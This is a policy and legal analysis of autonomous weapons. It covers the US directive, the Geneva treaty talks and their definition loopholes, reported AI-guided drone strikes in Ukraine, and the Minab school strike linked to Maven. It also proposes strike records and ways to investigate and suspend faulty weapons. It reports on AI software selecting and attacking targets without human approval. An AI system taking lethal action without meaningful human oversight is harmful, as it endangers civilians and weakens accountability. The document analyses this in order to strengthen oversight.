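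This route is quick partly because the rules are less strict about software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring the drone's new model under closer review. Closer review has some merit, because an officer who trusts a wrong label may strike the same civilian lorry that the autonomous weapon would have hit, but it would also slow down a use in which a person can still catch the error. A sensible compromise would require the same test on civilian lorries for both uses but let the theatre approve the drone's software without referring it to Washington.

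At 05:20 on Wednesday, the drone's software marks a lorry beside a farmhouse as a launcher. The lawyer in the operations centre can ask whether anyone has seen the launch rails, who is in the farmhouse, and whether any evidence apart from a two-day-old model supports the label. The lawyer does not need to discuss whether launchers are lawful targets.

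## National policy and the Geneva talks on human approval

The brigade chose software that only recommends targets, so an officer decides whether to strike the lorry beside the farmhouse. If it had used a fully reviewed autonomous weapon instead, American policy would not have required anyone to approve the individual strike. States have discussed stricter international rules for years at talks in Geneva. They have agreed on a working definition of these weapons, but not on whether any new rules should be binding.

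### What the American directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Because the standard covers commanders as well as operators, a commander can exercise this judgment before launch by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

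The directive also requires people who authorise or operate the weapon to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. A headquarters that wants an officer to approve every strike can therefore write that requirement into its rules of engagement, and operators must then comply.

The directive requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

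In the sample mission order, the search ends at 05:40. Suppose a weapon finds a launcher at 05:39:30 and needs 60 seconds to reach it. The strike would come 30 seconds too late, so the weapon must break off or request more time. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the weapon can only break off. Its software must therefore calculate the time of impact before the dive, not just check the time when it finds the launcher.

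The rule keeps a weapon within its limits but does not ensure that those limits are sensible. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could allow a search of 4,000 square kilometres for 40 hours and the weapon could still comply. The rule is also hard to apply to conditions that the weapon cannot sense, such as families leaving the village in the sample order.

The directive also requires the operator's screen to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A veto screen should therefore make it obvious that the weapon will attack if the operator does nothing. These requirements are meant to help operators make informed decisions about targets, but they mostly concern the state of the weapon. A screen could meet all of them without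 showing the street around the launcher or giving the operator enough time to study it.

The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due by the end of September, so anyone designing an approval procedure should check whether the Pentagon has replaced the 2023 text.

### Britain's position

Britain has distinguished between detecting a target and selecting one. According to Sari, British officials told the Geneva talks in 2018 that a system such as the Phalanx gun can detect targets using parameters set by its controller, but cannot both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. The officials saw less difficulty in automating detection than selection.

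This distinction could leave a great deal to the machine. A loitering munition that matches vehicles to a stored profile also works from parameters people set, so on the 2018 view it might only be detecting the launcher, even if no person has ever seen it.

The campaign group Action on Armed Violence has criticised Britain's current plans for autonomous targeting. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot tell how often its officers approve a mistaken strike.

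### Who selects the target under the Geneva texts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 states parties and works by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair collected the proposals in a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The version of 5 June 2026 led to a final report, which the group adopted in September, but neither document is binding.

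Paragraph 1 of the June text covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Under paragraph 1A, a weapon is still covered if people only choose a set of potential targets or describe their characteristics, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

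The four weapons in the sample order are covered because the commander approved two models of launcher and left the weapons to find individual vehicles. A missile that an officer fires at one particular launcher is not covered.

The phrase "group of targets" could have created a large loophole by letting a commander describe every launcher in the valley as one group. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair addressed this in September by recording the understanding that people must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. A weapon that decides which members of a class to attack is still covered.

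The September report also changed the definition. The new definition covers systems "capable of" performing the three functions in a way that results in loss of life, and the chair explained that a system's intended purpose does not matter. The components now only have to be "operating together", whereas the June text required them to be "functionally integrated".

Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could cover much looser networks. For example, one sensor might find a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might check it, and the closest weapon might attack. The combination could change from one strike to the next, so lawyers might not know in advance which components to review.

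### How a nominal approval could avoid the definition

Suppose the weapons find 12 vehicles and report them to an officer, who presses "approve" for each after 2.5 seconds. The attacks arguably fall outside the definition, because the officer has formally determined every specific target and paragraph 1A does not require the officer to have examined anything.

A smaller human contribution might also take a weapon outside the definition, which covers only weapons that identify, select *and* engage a target without human intervention. If an operator only confirms the label "launcher", a state could argue that a person identified the target, even though the weapon still chooses which launcher to attack and when.

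In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari proposes removing "identify" from the definition of autonomous weapons and treating it as part of "select". A token human contribution to identifying targets would then no longer exclude a weapon from the definition. The group had tried this wording in May 2025, but some states considered identification a separate phase and worried that the change would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other systems. The chair restored "identify" that December.

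Sari's change would close the loophole for an operator who only confirms a label, but not for the officer who approves all 12 strikes without examining them. The words "capable of" help if the weapon can also attack without approval, although a state could still argue that a person determined the target in a particular attack. A manufacturer could also avoid those words by removing the fully autonomous mode and requiring a button press before every strike.

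A weapon outside the definition is still subject to the existing duties to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm. It would be exempt only from the additional measures in the Geneva text, such as human control suited to the situation. To close the loophole, states could say that a person determines a target only if that person has enough evidence and time to reject it.

### Human control, legal assessment and responsibility

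Paragraph 12 of the June text calls for human judgment and control at a level suited to the weapon and the situation. Paragraph 12A places the weapons under a responsible chain of command and calls for human assessment of legal obligations. This wording could mean that a person must make the assessment, or only that a person must answer for it.

In his Lieber Institute article, Sari accepts only the weaker meaning because he thinks the stricter one would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. That result would not fit a text that prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Under the stricter meaning, the ICRC's approach would still allow some autonomous weapons, but not in the farmed valley.

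The United States objects to the term "human control". In March 2026, its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The delegation argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards other states wanted, and that those standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. The American wording would make pre-authorisation easier to defend, since a commander can exercise judgement and care before launch without being able to control the weapon afterwards.

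It has never been clear whether human control before launch is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* says the chair asked states whether they accepted that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. By September 2026 the draft referred to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

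Türkiye, whose manufacturers produce loitering munitions, gave the clearest defence of pre-authorisation. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the report does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Other states do not have to accept this interpretation, but Türkiye made its support for the report conditional on a set of such understandings.

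The June text also requires the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September the chair wanted both the weapon's operation and its effects to be predictable, according to a United Nations transcript. Effects are harder to predict because they also depend on who is near the target. According to the United Nations record, Chile complained that the September draft gave explainability less weight than the other three qualities.

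States found it easier to agree on responsibility. The December 2025 draft stated that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. Peru praised the same principle in the September draft.

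Under this principle, an army could not blame the weapon for destroying a tractor. But the principle alone does not establish whether the commander who set the limits, the officer who approved the strike or the engineer who retrained the software should answer for it. An approval procedure should settle this before launch by naming the person responsible for each decision.

### What states gave up for agreement in September

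The chair removed from the final draft a paragraph that Chile described as prohibiting the manufacture of autonomous weapons that forces could not use lawfully. The chair explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba and New Zealand were among the states that regretted the deletion.

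Most speakers nevertheless supported the draft or said they could work with it. Britain called it clearer and more concise. Switzerland regarded it as the minimum basis for moving forward, while Norway said the draft hardly reflected the ambitions it had brought to the talks.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Support for such negotiations had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the rolling text. A year later, more than 70 supported using the group's work as a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

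### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states instead asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that after the group drafts the instrument, the states will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

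According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Supporters made several concessions to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2:00 on the last morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30.

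Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. It also cited an earlier paper in which it called for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye had said in September that the expert group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, so the number firmly committed to a treaty may be lower.

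The existing rules on targeting apply to these weapons, as Russia says. But states that accept those rules still disagree about whether a person must assess each target, and a treaty could settle that question. A treaty would help less if states adopted the September definition without addressing approvals given in name only.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold points out that Russia and the United States can each veto binding rules under the convention, and concludes that states that want a treaty will have to seek it elsewhere. Even if the group finishes its draft in 2028, a binding protocol would need consensus and would apply only to the states that joined it.

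### One pre-authorised strike under each text

At 05:20, a weapon operating under the sample mission order finds a tracked launcher that nobody had seen before. The launcher is inside the search area and more than 500 metres from the village, and both sensors match it to the target profile. The weapon attacks without contacting headquarters.

| Text | Would it allow the strike? | Status |
|---|---|---|
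| American directive | Yes, if the weapon has passed its reviews and completes the strike within its limits | Binding policy for American forces |
| Britain's 2018 statement | It does not clearly rule the strike out, since people set the target parameters | Diplomatic position |
| June text, if a person must answer for the legal assessment | Yes, if human control before launch is enough for this valley | Draft |
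| June text, if a person must make the legal assessment | No, because the commander cannot assess every possible strike in advance | Draft |
| September report | Probably, if human control before launch is enough | Agreed but not binding |
| November decision | It sets no rule for strikes | Mandate to draft an instrument |

The law of war applies in every case. If an officer could have examined the launcher through a drone's camera without losing the target, the commander may have failed to take a feasible precaution even though the strike complied with the directive.

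If the weapon had sent the officer a picture and waited for approval, the strike would arguably have fallen outside the Geneva definition. None of the texts in the table sets a minimum time for the officer to look at the picture.

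## Combat use, investigation and correction

Drones have probably already attacked targets in combat without a person approving each one. The clearest reports concern a Ukrainian test in 2024 and a Russian attack in 2026. By contrast, in the American strike on a school in Iran in February 2026, officers appear to have planned and approved the strike in advance, with software only assisting them.

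### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024 Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, with nobody controlling them after launch. Matthew Sparkes of *New Scientist* reported the test in June 2026 after Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described it. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, engineers programmed the drones to fly 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself.

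Kokhanovskyy described a very broad authorisation. The drones had no radio link and sent no video, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed". So people chose the area and the time, and the software apparently chose which people and objects to attack there. The news reports do not give the size of the area, which matters a great deal because a search radius of 500 metres covers 0.8 square kilometres, while a radius of 2 km covers 12.6.

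Taken literally, his description would include wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. The law of war protects them, so attacking them would be unlawful even at a front with no civilians. He may have been exaggerating, since the software must have had some profile of what to attack.

Another Ukrainian account makes the mode sound more like a backup. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses its link, well beyond its own side's positions. A commander who orders a search without a link has accepted its risks, but one who sends out a piloted drone may get an autonomous attack only because the enemy jammed the signal. The order for a piloted flight therefore needs limits for both modes.

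The drones sent nothing back, so the Ukrainians later flew piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to Niles in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Even if a different drone caused each of these losses, they account for only three of the ten drones. The other seven may have crashed, found nothing or hit something that the later flights missed.

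The main witness, Kokhanovskyy, has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Ukrainian military officials did not answer *New Scientist*'s questions about the test. Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions stopped the project. One academic inferred instead that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved, but the evidence of two bodies and a truck is too limited to support that inference.

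### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported in August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was supposed to choose its final target by itself. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it never reached them because it failed to get round a nearby building. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and scattered shrapnel.

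Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence in detail. It comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, and varies in strength.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody was steering the drone | Whether it chose a target or flew to a stored position |
| Terrain images in the onboard computer | It could keep to its course by comparing them with the ground | The same |
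| Code listing types of target | It could recognise and attack those types | Whether it had selected anything before it crashed |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | It had enough computing power for image recognition | What the software used that power for |

The drone very probably flew without an operator, and its designers probably meant it to pick out a tank. But it crashed before it reached one, and the news reports mention no log of its decisions, so it may not have selected anything on this flight. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware in them was its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article.

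An investigator should begin by asking why the operators chose to send explosives to this petrol station, which was in a city and would normally be a civilian object. The deaths do not seem to have resulted from a recognition error. Even a drone that could identify every propane tank perfectly might have hit the wall, and if it had reached the tanks, the explosion might have killed more people.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) argues that existing law struggles to assign blame for such deaths because the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But by the other accounts, the operators also selected the petrol station, and they could have foreseen that attacking its gas tanks could kill someone, even without knowing who would be there. The argument is more convincing for weapons that kill unforeseeably while nobody is watching, because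 a criminal conviction would require proof of intent. Even then, the state remains responsible for violations by its armed forces.

Russia could also dispute whether this was an autonomous weapon under the definition discussed in Geneva, which does not cover attacks where people determine the specific target. The drone only had to choose which part of the target to hit if the target was the whole petrol station, but it was meant to select the target itself if each tank counted separately. Similar disputes are likely, since Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea.

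### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyiba elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), but other counts are lower.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *Newsweek* reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped them do so. Planning had begun long before, so the average does not show how long officers had to examine each target. "Helped" could mean that Maven found a target, matched it with a weapon, or only displayed a file that an analyst had written years before.

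The school was almost certainly a planned target, although the planners seem to have thought it was part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that officials appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence to create the targeting packages. A site with a prepared package, struck on the first day of a long-planned campaign, is unlikely to have been a target of opportunity, but only the Pentagon's findings could settle this.

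*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, summarises American media reports from September on some of those unpublished findings. The United States had identified the site as a military facility many years earlier. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, more than six years before the strike, but they recorded it in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database.

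Extra time and checks did not help, probably because the checks relied on the same record. If a database lists a school as part of a base, staff who verify the target against it will confirm the mistake. When they estimate civilian harm, they will also treat the building as the target rather than as a place where civilians may be. Three independent checks that each catch 90 percent of errors let through only one error in 1,000, but if all three rely on the same outdated entry, the second and third add almost nothing. A drone crew watching the site for ten minutes, as in dynamic targeting, might have seen the children.

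Staff had time to check the sites again. At ten minutes per site, 20 analysts could check 1,000 sites against recent images in a little over eight hours, or 167 hours of work in total. Some sites would need much longer, but the planners had months.

Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Archived copies of the school's website show that the school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Stewart and Ali. The compound may well have been a lawful target, but that would not make the school one. Planners who knew about the pupils would have had to include them in the estimate of civilian harm.

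According to the reported findings, overreliance on Maven was also to blame. Some Central Command staff had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC considers the risk of overreliance greatest when people are tired and hurried (quoted in Gault, *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, told reporters that it is responsible neither for the underlying data nor for identifying flaws in intelligence. It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The software may have worked as designed, in which case staff relied on it for a check that Palantir had never agreed to provide.

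Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). A human decision would not have protected the school if the officer saw only the outdated entry. A company also cannot correct its model if it cannot find out whether the model contributed to a mistake.

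*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article based on a Bloomberg investigation, has a misleading headline. It mentions only AI, but the text also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes, including cuts at the office responsible for protecting civilians. These causes may be connected, since a smaller staff has more reason to rely on software.

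The Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike. Some officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to CCTV, and two stages of damage assessment pointed to the same conclusion within a week. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. President Trump nevertheless said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us." In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*.

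By early July, it had also not begun the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced this review, but one of CNN's sources said both could have taken place at the same time.

### What a strike record should contain

Investigators need records that staff and weapons made at the time, because people's memories change once they know what a missile hit.

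| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data from before and after the match | What the object looked like and who was near it |
| Match score and required score | How close the match was, and whether a stricter setting would have prevented the strike |
| Software version and target profile | Whether lawyers had reviewed this version |
| Limits in force, including late changes | Whether the weapon was allowed to attack at that place and time |
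| Sources and dates of the intelligence | When somebody last confirmed what the site was used for |
| Who could intervene, with their screens and radio links | Whether anyone had the evidence, time and means to stop the strike |

The last row should include people who could have removed the target days earlier. In Minab, the analysts who noticed the school in 2019 may have mattered more than the officer who gave final approval.

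Weapons should also record some of the objects they reject. Without these records, investigators can count wrong strikes but cannot calculate how often a weapon misclassifies a civilian vehicle as a target.

A munition usually destroys its own memory when it explodes. Staff can save copies of the software, target profile and limits before launch, but the weapon matches a target to the profile only after launch. Even with a poor radio link, it could send a short message before it dives. At 50 kilobits a second, a 200-kilobyte picture takes 32 seconds to send, while 500 bytes of text takes less than a tenth of a second and can hold the time, position, score and software version. If the weapon must stay silent, another drone can film the strike, or engineers can put the record in a memory unit built to survive the explosion.

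Wreckage is a poor source of evidence. In Zaporizhzhia, much of the evidence shown to reporters came from drones that had failed to explode, and such drones may not be typical. The computer the investigators examined was also unencrypted. Armed forces have good reasons to encrypt such computers, but then only the state that launched the weapon can read its records.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone operates under jamming with no input from a pilot, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even afterwards. That fits the Bakhmut test, but the lack of a record is partly a design choice, and a commander can refuse to release a weapon that leaves none. Requiring records would make cheap drones more expensive, and a few might give away their position by transmitting, but these drawbacks are acceptable where civilians may be present.

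### Separating the causes of a wrong strike

Suppose a weapon destroys a tracked harvester at 05:26 in the hypothetical river crossing. Investigators can't tell from the wreck what caused the mistake, so they have to rely on the records.

| What the records show | Main failure | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| The harvester scored above the required level, although tests had shown that the software rejected such machines | Design | The software and its tests |
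| Analysts had labelled pictures of harvesters as launchers | Intelligence | The image library and its checks |
| The commander knew that the software confused the two but sent it over farmland at harvest time | Authorisation | The limits, and who may set them |
| An operator could see the machine's cutting blades and had time to stop the strike, but did not | Operator | Training, workload or discipline |

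Investigators can test these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can run the recorded sensor data through the software version that lawyers approved. If that version rejects the harvester as a target, the later update probably caused the error. If both versions accept it, the fault predates the update and the original tests missed it.

They can test the operator's decision in a similar way. Ten other trained operators watch the recording on the same screen, with the same time limit, mixed in with other recordings so that they do not know which strike went wrong. If eight of them also miss the blades, punishing the original operator will not prevent the next mistake, and it is more useful to examine the screen or the time limit. If all ten stop the strike, the original operator's conduct deserves closer attention, though fatigue and a crowded radio channel may still explain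 the mistake.

Several failures can contribute to one strike. In Minab, the outdated entry was an intelligence failure, and keeping the correction in a separate system was a design failure. If officers approved the site without asking when anyone had last checked it, that was an authorisation failure. Individual operators may also have been at fault, but that depends on what the staff saw on their screens, which the public does not know.

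Investigators should not come from the unit that ordered the strike. Under Deveraux's accountability pillar, commanders answer for unintended attacks, which gives them a reason to blame the software. The manufacturer has a reason to blame anything else. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable as well and objects that the September report from Geneva assigns them no responsibility. Liability would encourage better testing, but it could make companies less willing to hand over evidence. Contracts signed before the weapon enters service should therefore give investigators access to the software and its logs.

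### When to suspend a weapon and how to change its limits

Commanders should suspend a weapon without waiting for a complete investigation if it attacks outside its limits, runs unapproved software, or hits a civilian object for a reason that other weapons may share. They should also suspend it if a record is missing, because without one nobody can rule out a shared fault.

Some errors are expected, and statistics can help show when there are too many. Suppose reviewers accepted a rate of one false match per 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the weapons have now examined 2,000, so two false matches are expected. Chance alone would produce four or more about 14 percent of the time, but six or more less than 2 percent of the time. Six false matches would therefore be good evidence that the weapon performs worse than in its tests. But if the records of the first error reveal a software fault, there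 is no reason to wait for more errors before acting.

A suspension should cover everything that might share the fault and as little else as possible. If the weapon confuses harvesters with launchers, the brigade could require per-target approval over farmland and keep its existing rules elsewhere. In 2003 commanders barred Patriot's fully automatic mode but did not withdraw the batteries, which were still needed to stop ballistic missiles. Withdrawing a weapon completely can leave troops undefended or lead commanders to use something less precise.

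Commanders can also suspend the use of intelligence. Within a week of the Minab strike, evidence began to emerge that outdated intelligence was partly to blame. Central Command could have told every targeting cell to recheck fixed sites that nobody had examined recently, without naming anyone involved. CNN's sources say it instead restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the information.

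The new limits should match the cause. If tractors entered the area after the last drone survey, staff can shorten the search or keep a drone overhead. If a drone hit a building on its way to the target, it needs a safer route, and better image recognition would not help. If the intelligence was outdated, an expiry date could prevent a repeat. A fixed site could drop off the strike list automatically if nobody had confirmed its use in the past 30 days, so that removing it would not depend on a busy officer noticing the date.

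Lifting a restriction takes more evidence than imposing it. If five strikes in a row hit real launchers, the true error rate could still be as high as 45 percent (the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit). Before the weapon returns to farmland, engineers should show that the corrected software rejects the original harvester and many machines that were not used to develop it. Someone other than the commander who wants to use the weapon should then decide whether to lift the restriction.

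### A database of incidents

A brigade that learns about harvesters from its own mistake may not share the lesson with a brigade in another country that uses the same software. The repository of failures and near misses in the US Senate committee's draft would address this.

Near misses, in which an operator stops a wrong match, would probably provide most of the evidence. If the software makes 30 wrong matches and operators stop 27 of them, a database of completed strikes contains only three cases. Analysts who had all 30 cases might see that 20 involved the same model of crane truck. Operators are unlikely to report near misses if each report may count against them. Civil aviation in the United States deals with this by having pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to suspend their licences. An office outside the chain of command could likewise run a military database,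 although deliberate violations would still have to go to prosecutors.

In 2019, the analysts recorded the correct information about the site in Minab, but in a place where the people who built the targeting packages apparently did not see it. An incident database therefore needs to link each finding to the target lists, software versions and mission limits it affects. If a report identifies a problem with crane trucks, every unit that uses the same target profile should receive a warning before its next launch, and a named official should have a deadline for correcting the profile.

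Full publication would help the enemy, who could, for example, disguise a launcher as a harvester after learning that a weapon ignores harvesters. Match thresholds and sensor recordings can reasonably stay secret, but the date and place of a strike, the number of civilians killed and the general cause rarely need to. The senators who wrote to the Pentagon in July asked for an unclassified account of this kind. Publishing the death toll and the age of the intelligence behind the Minab strike would give Iran little it could use, since it already knows the building was a school.
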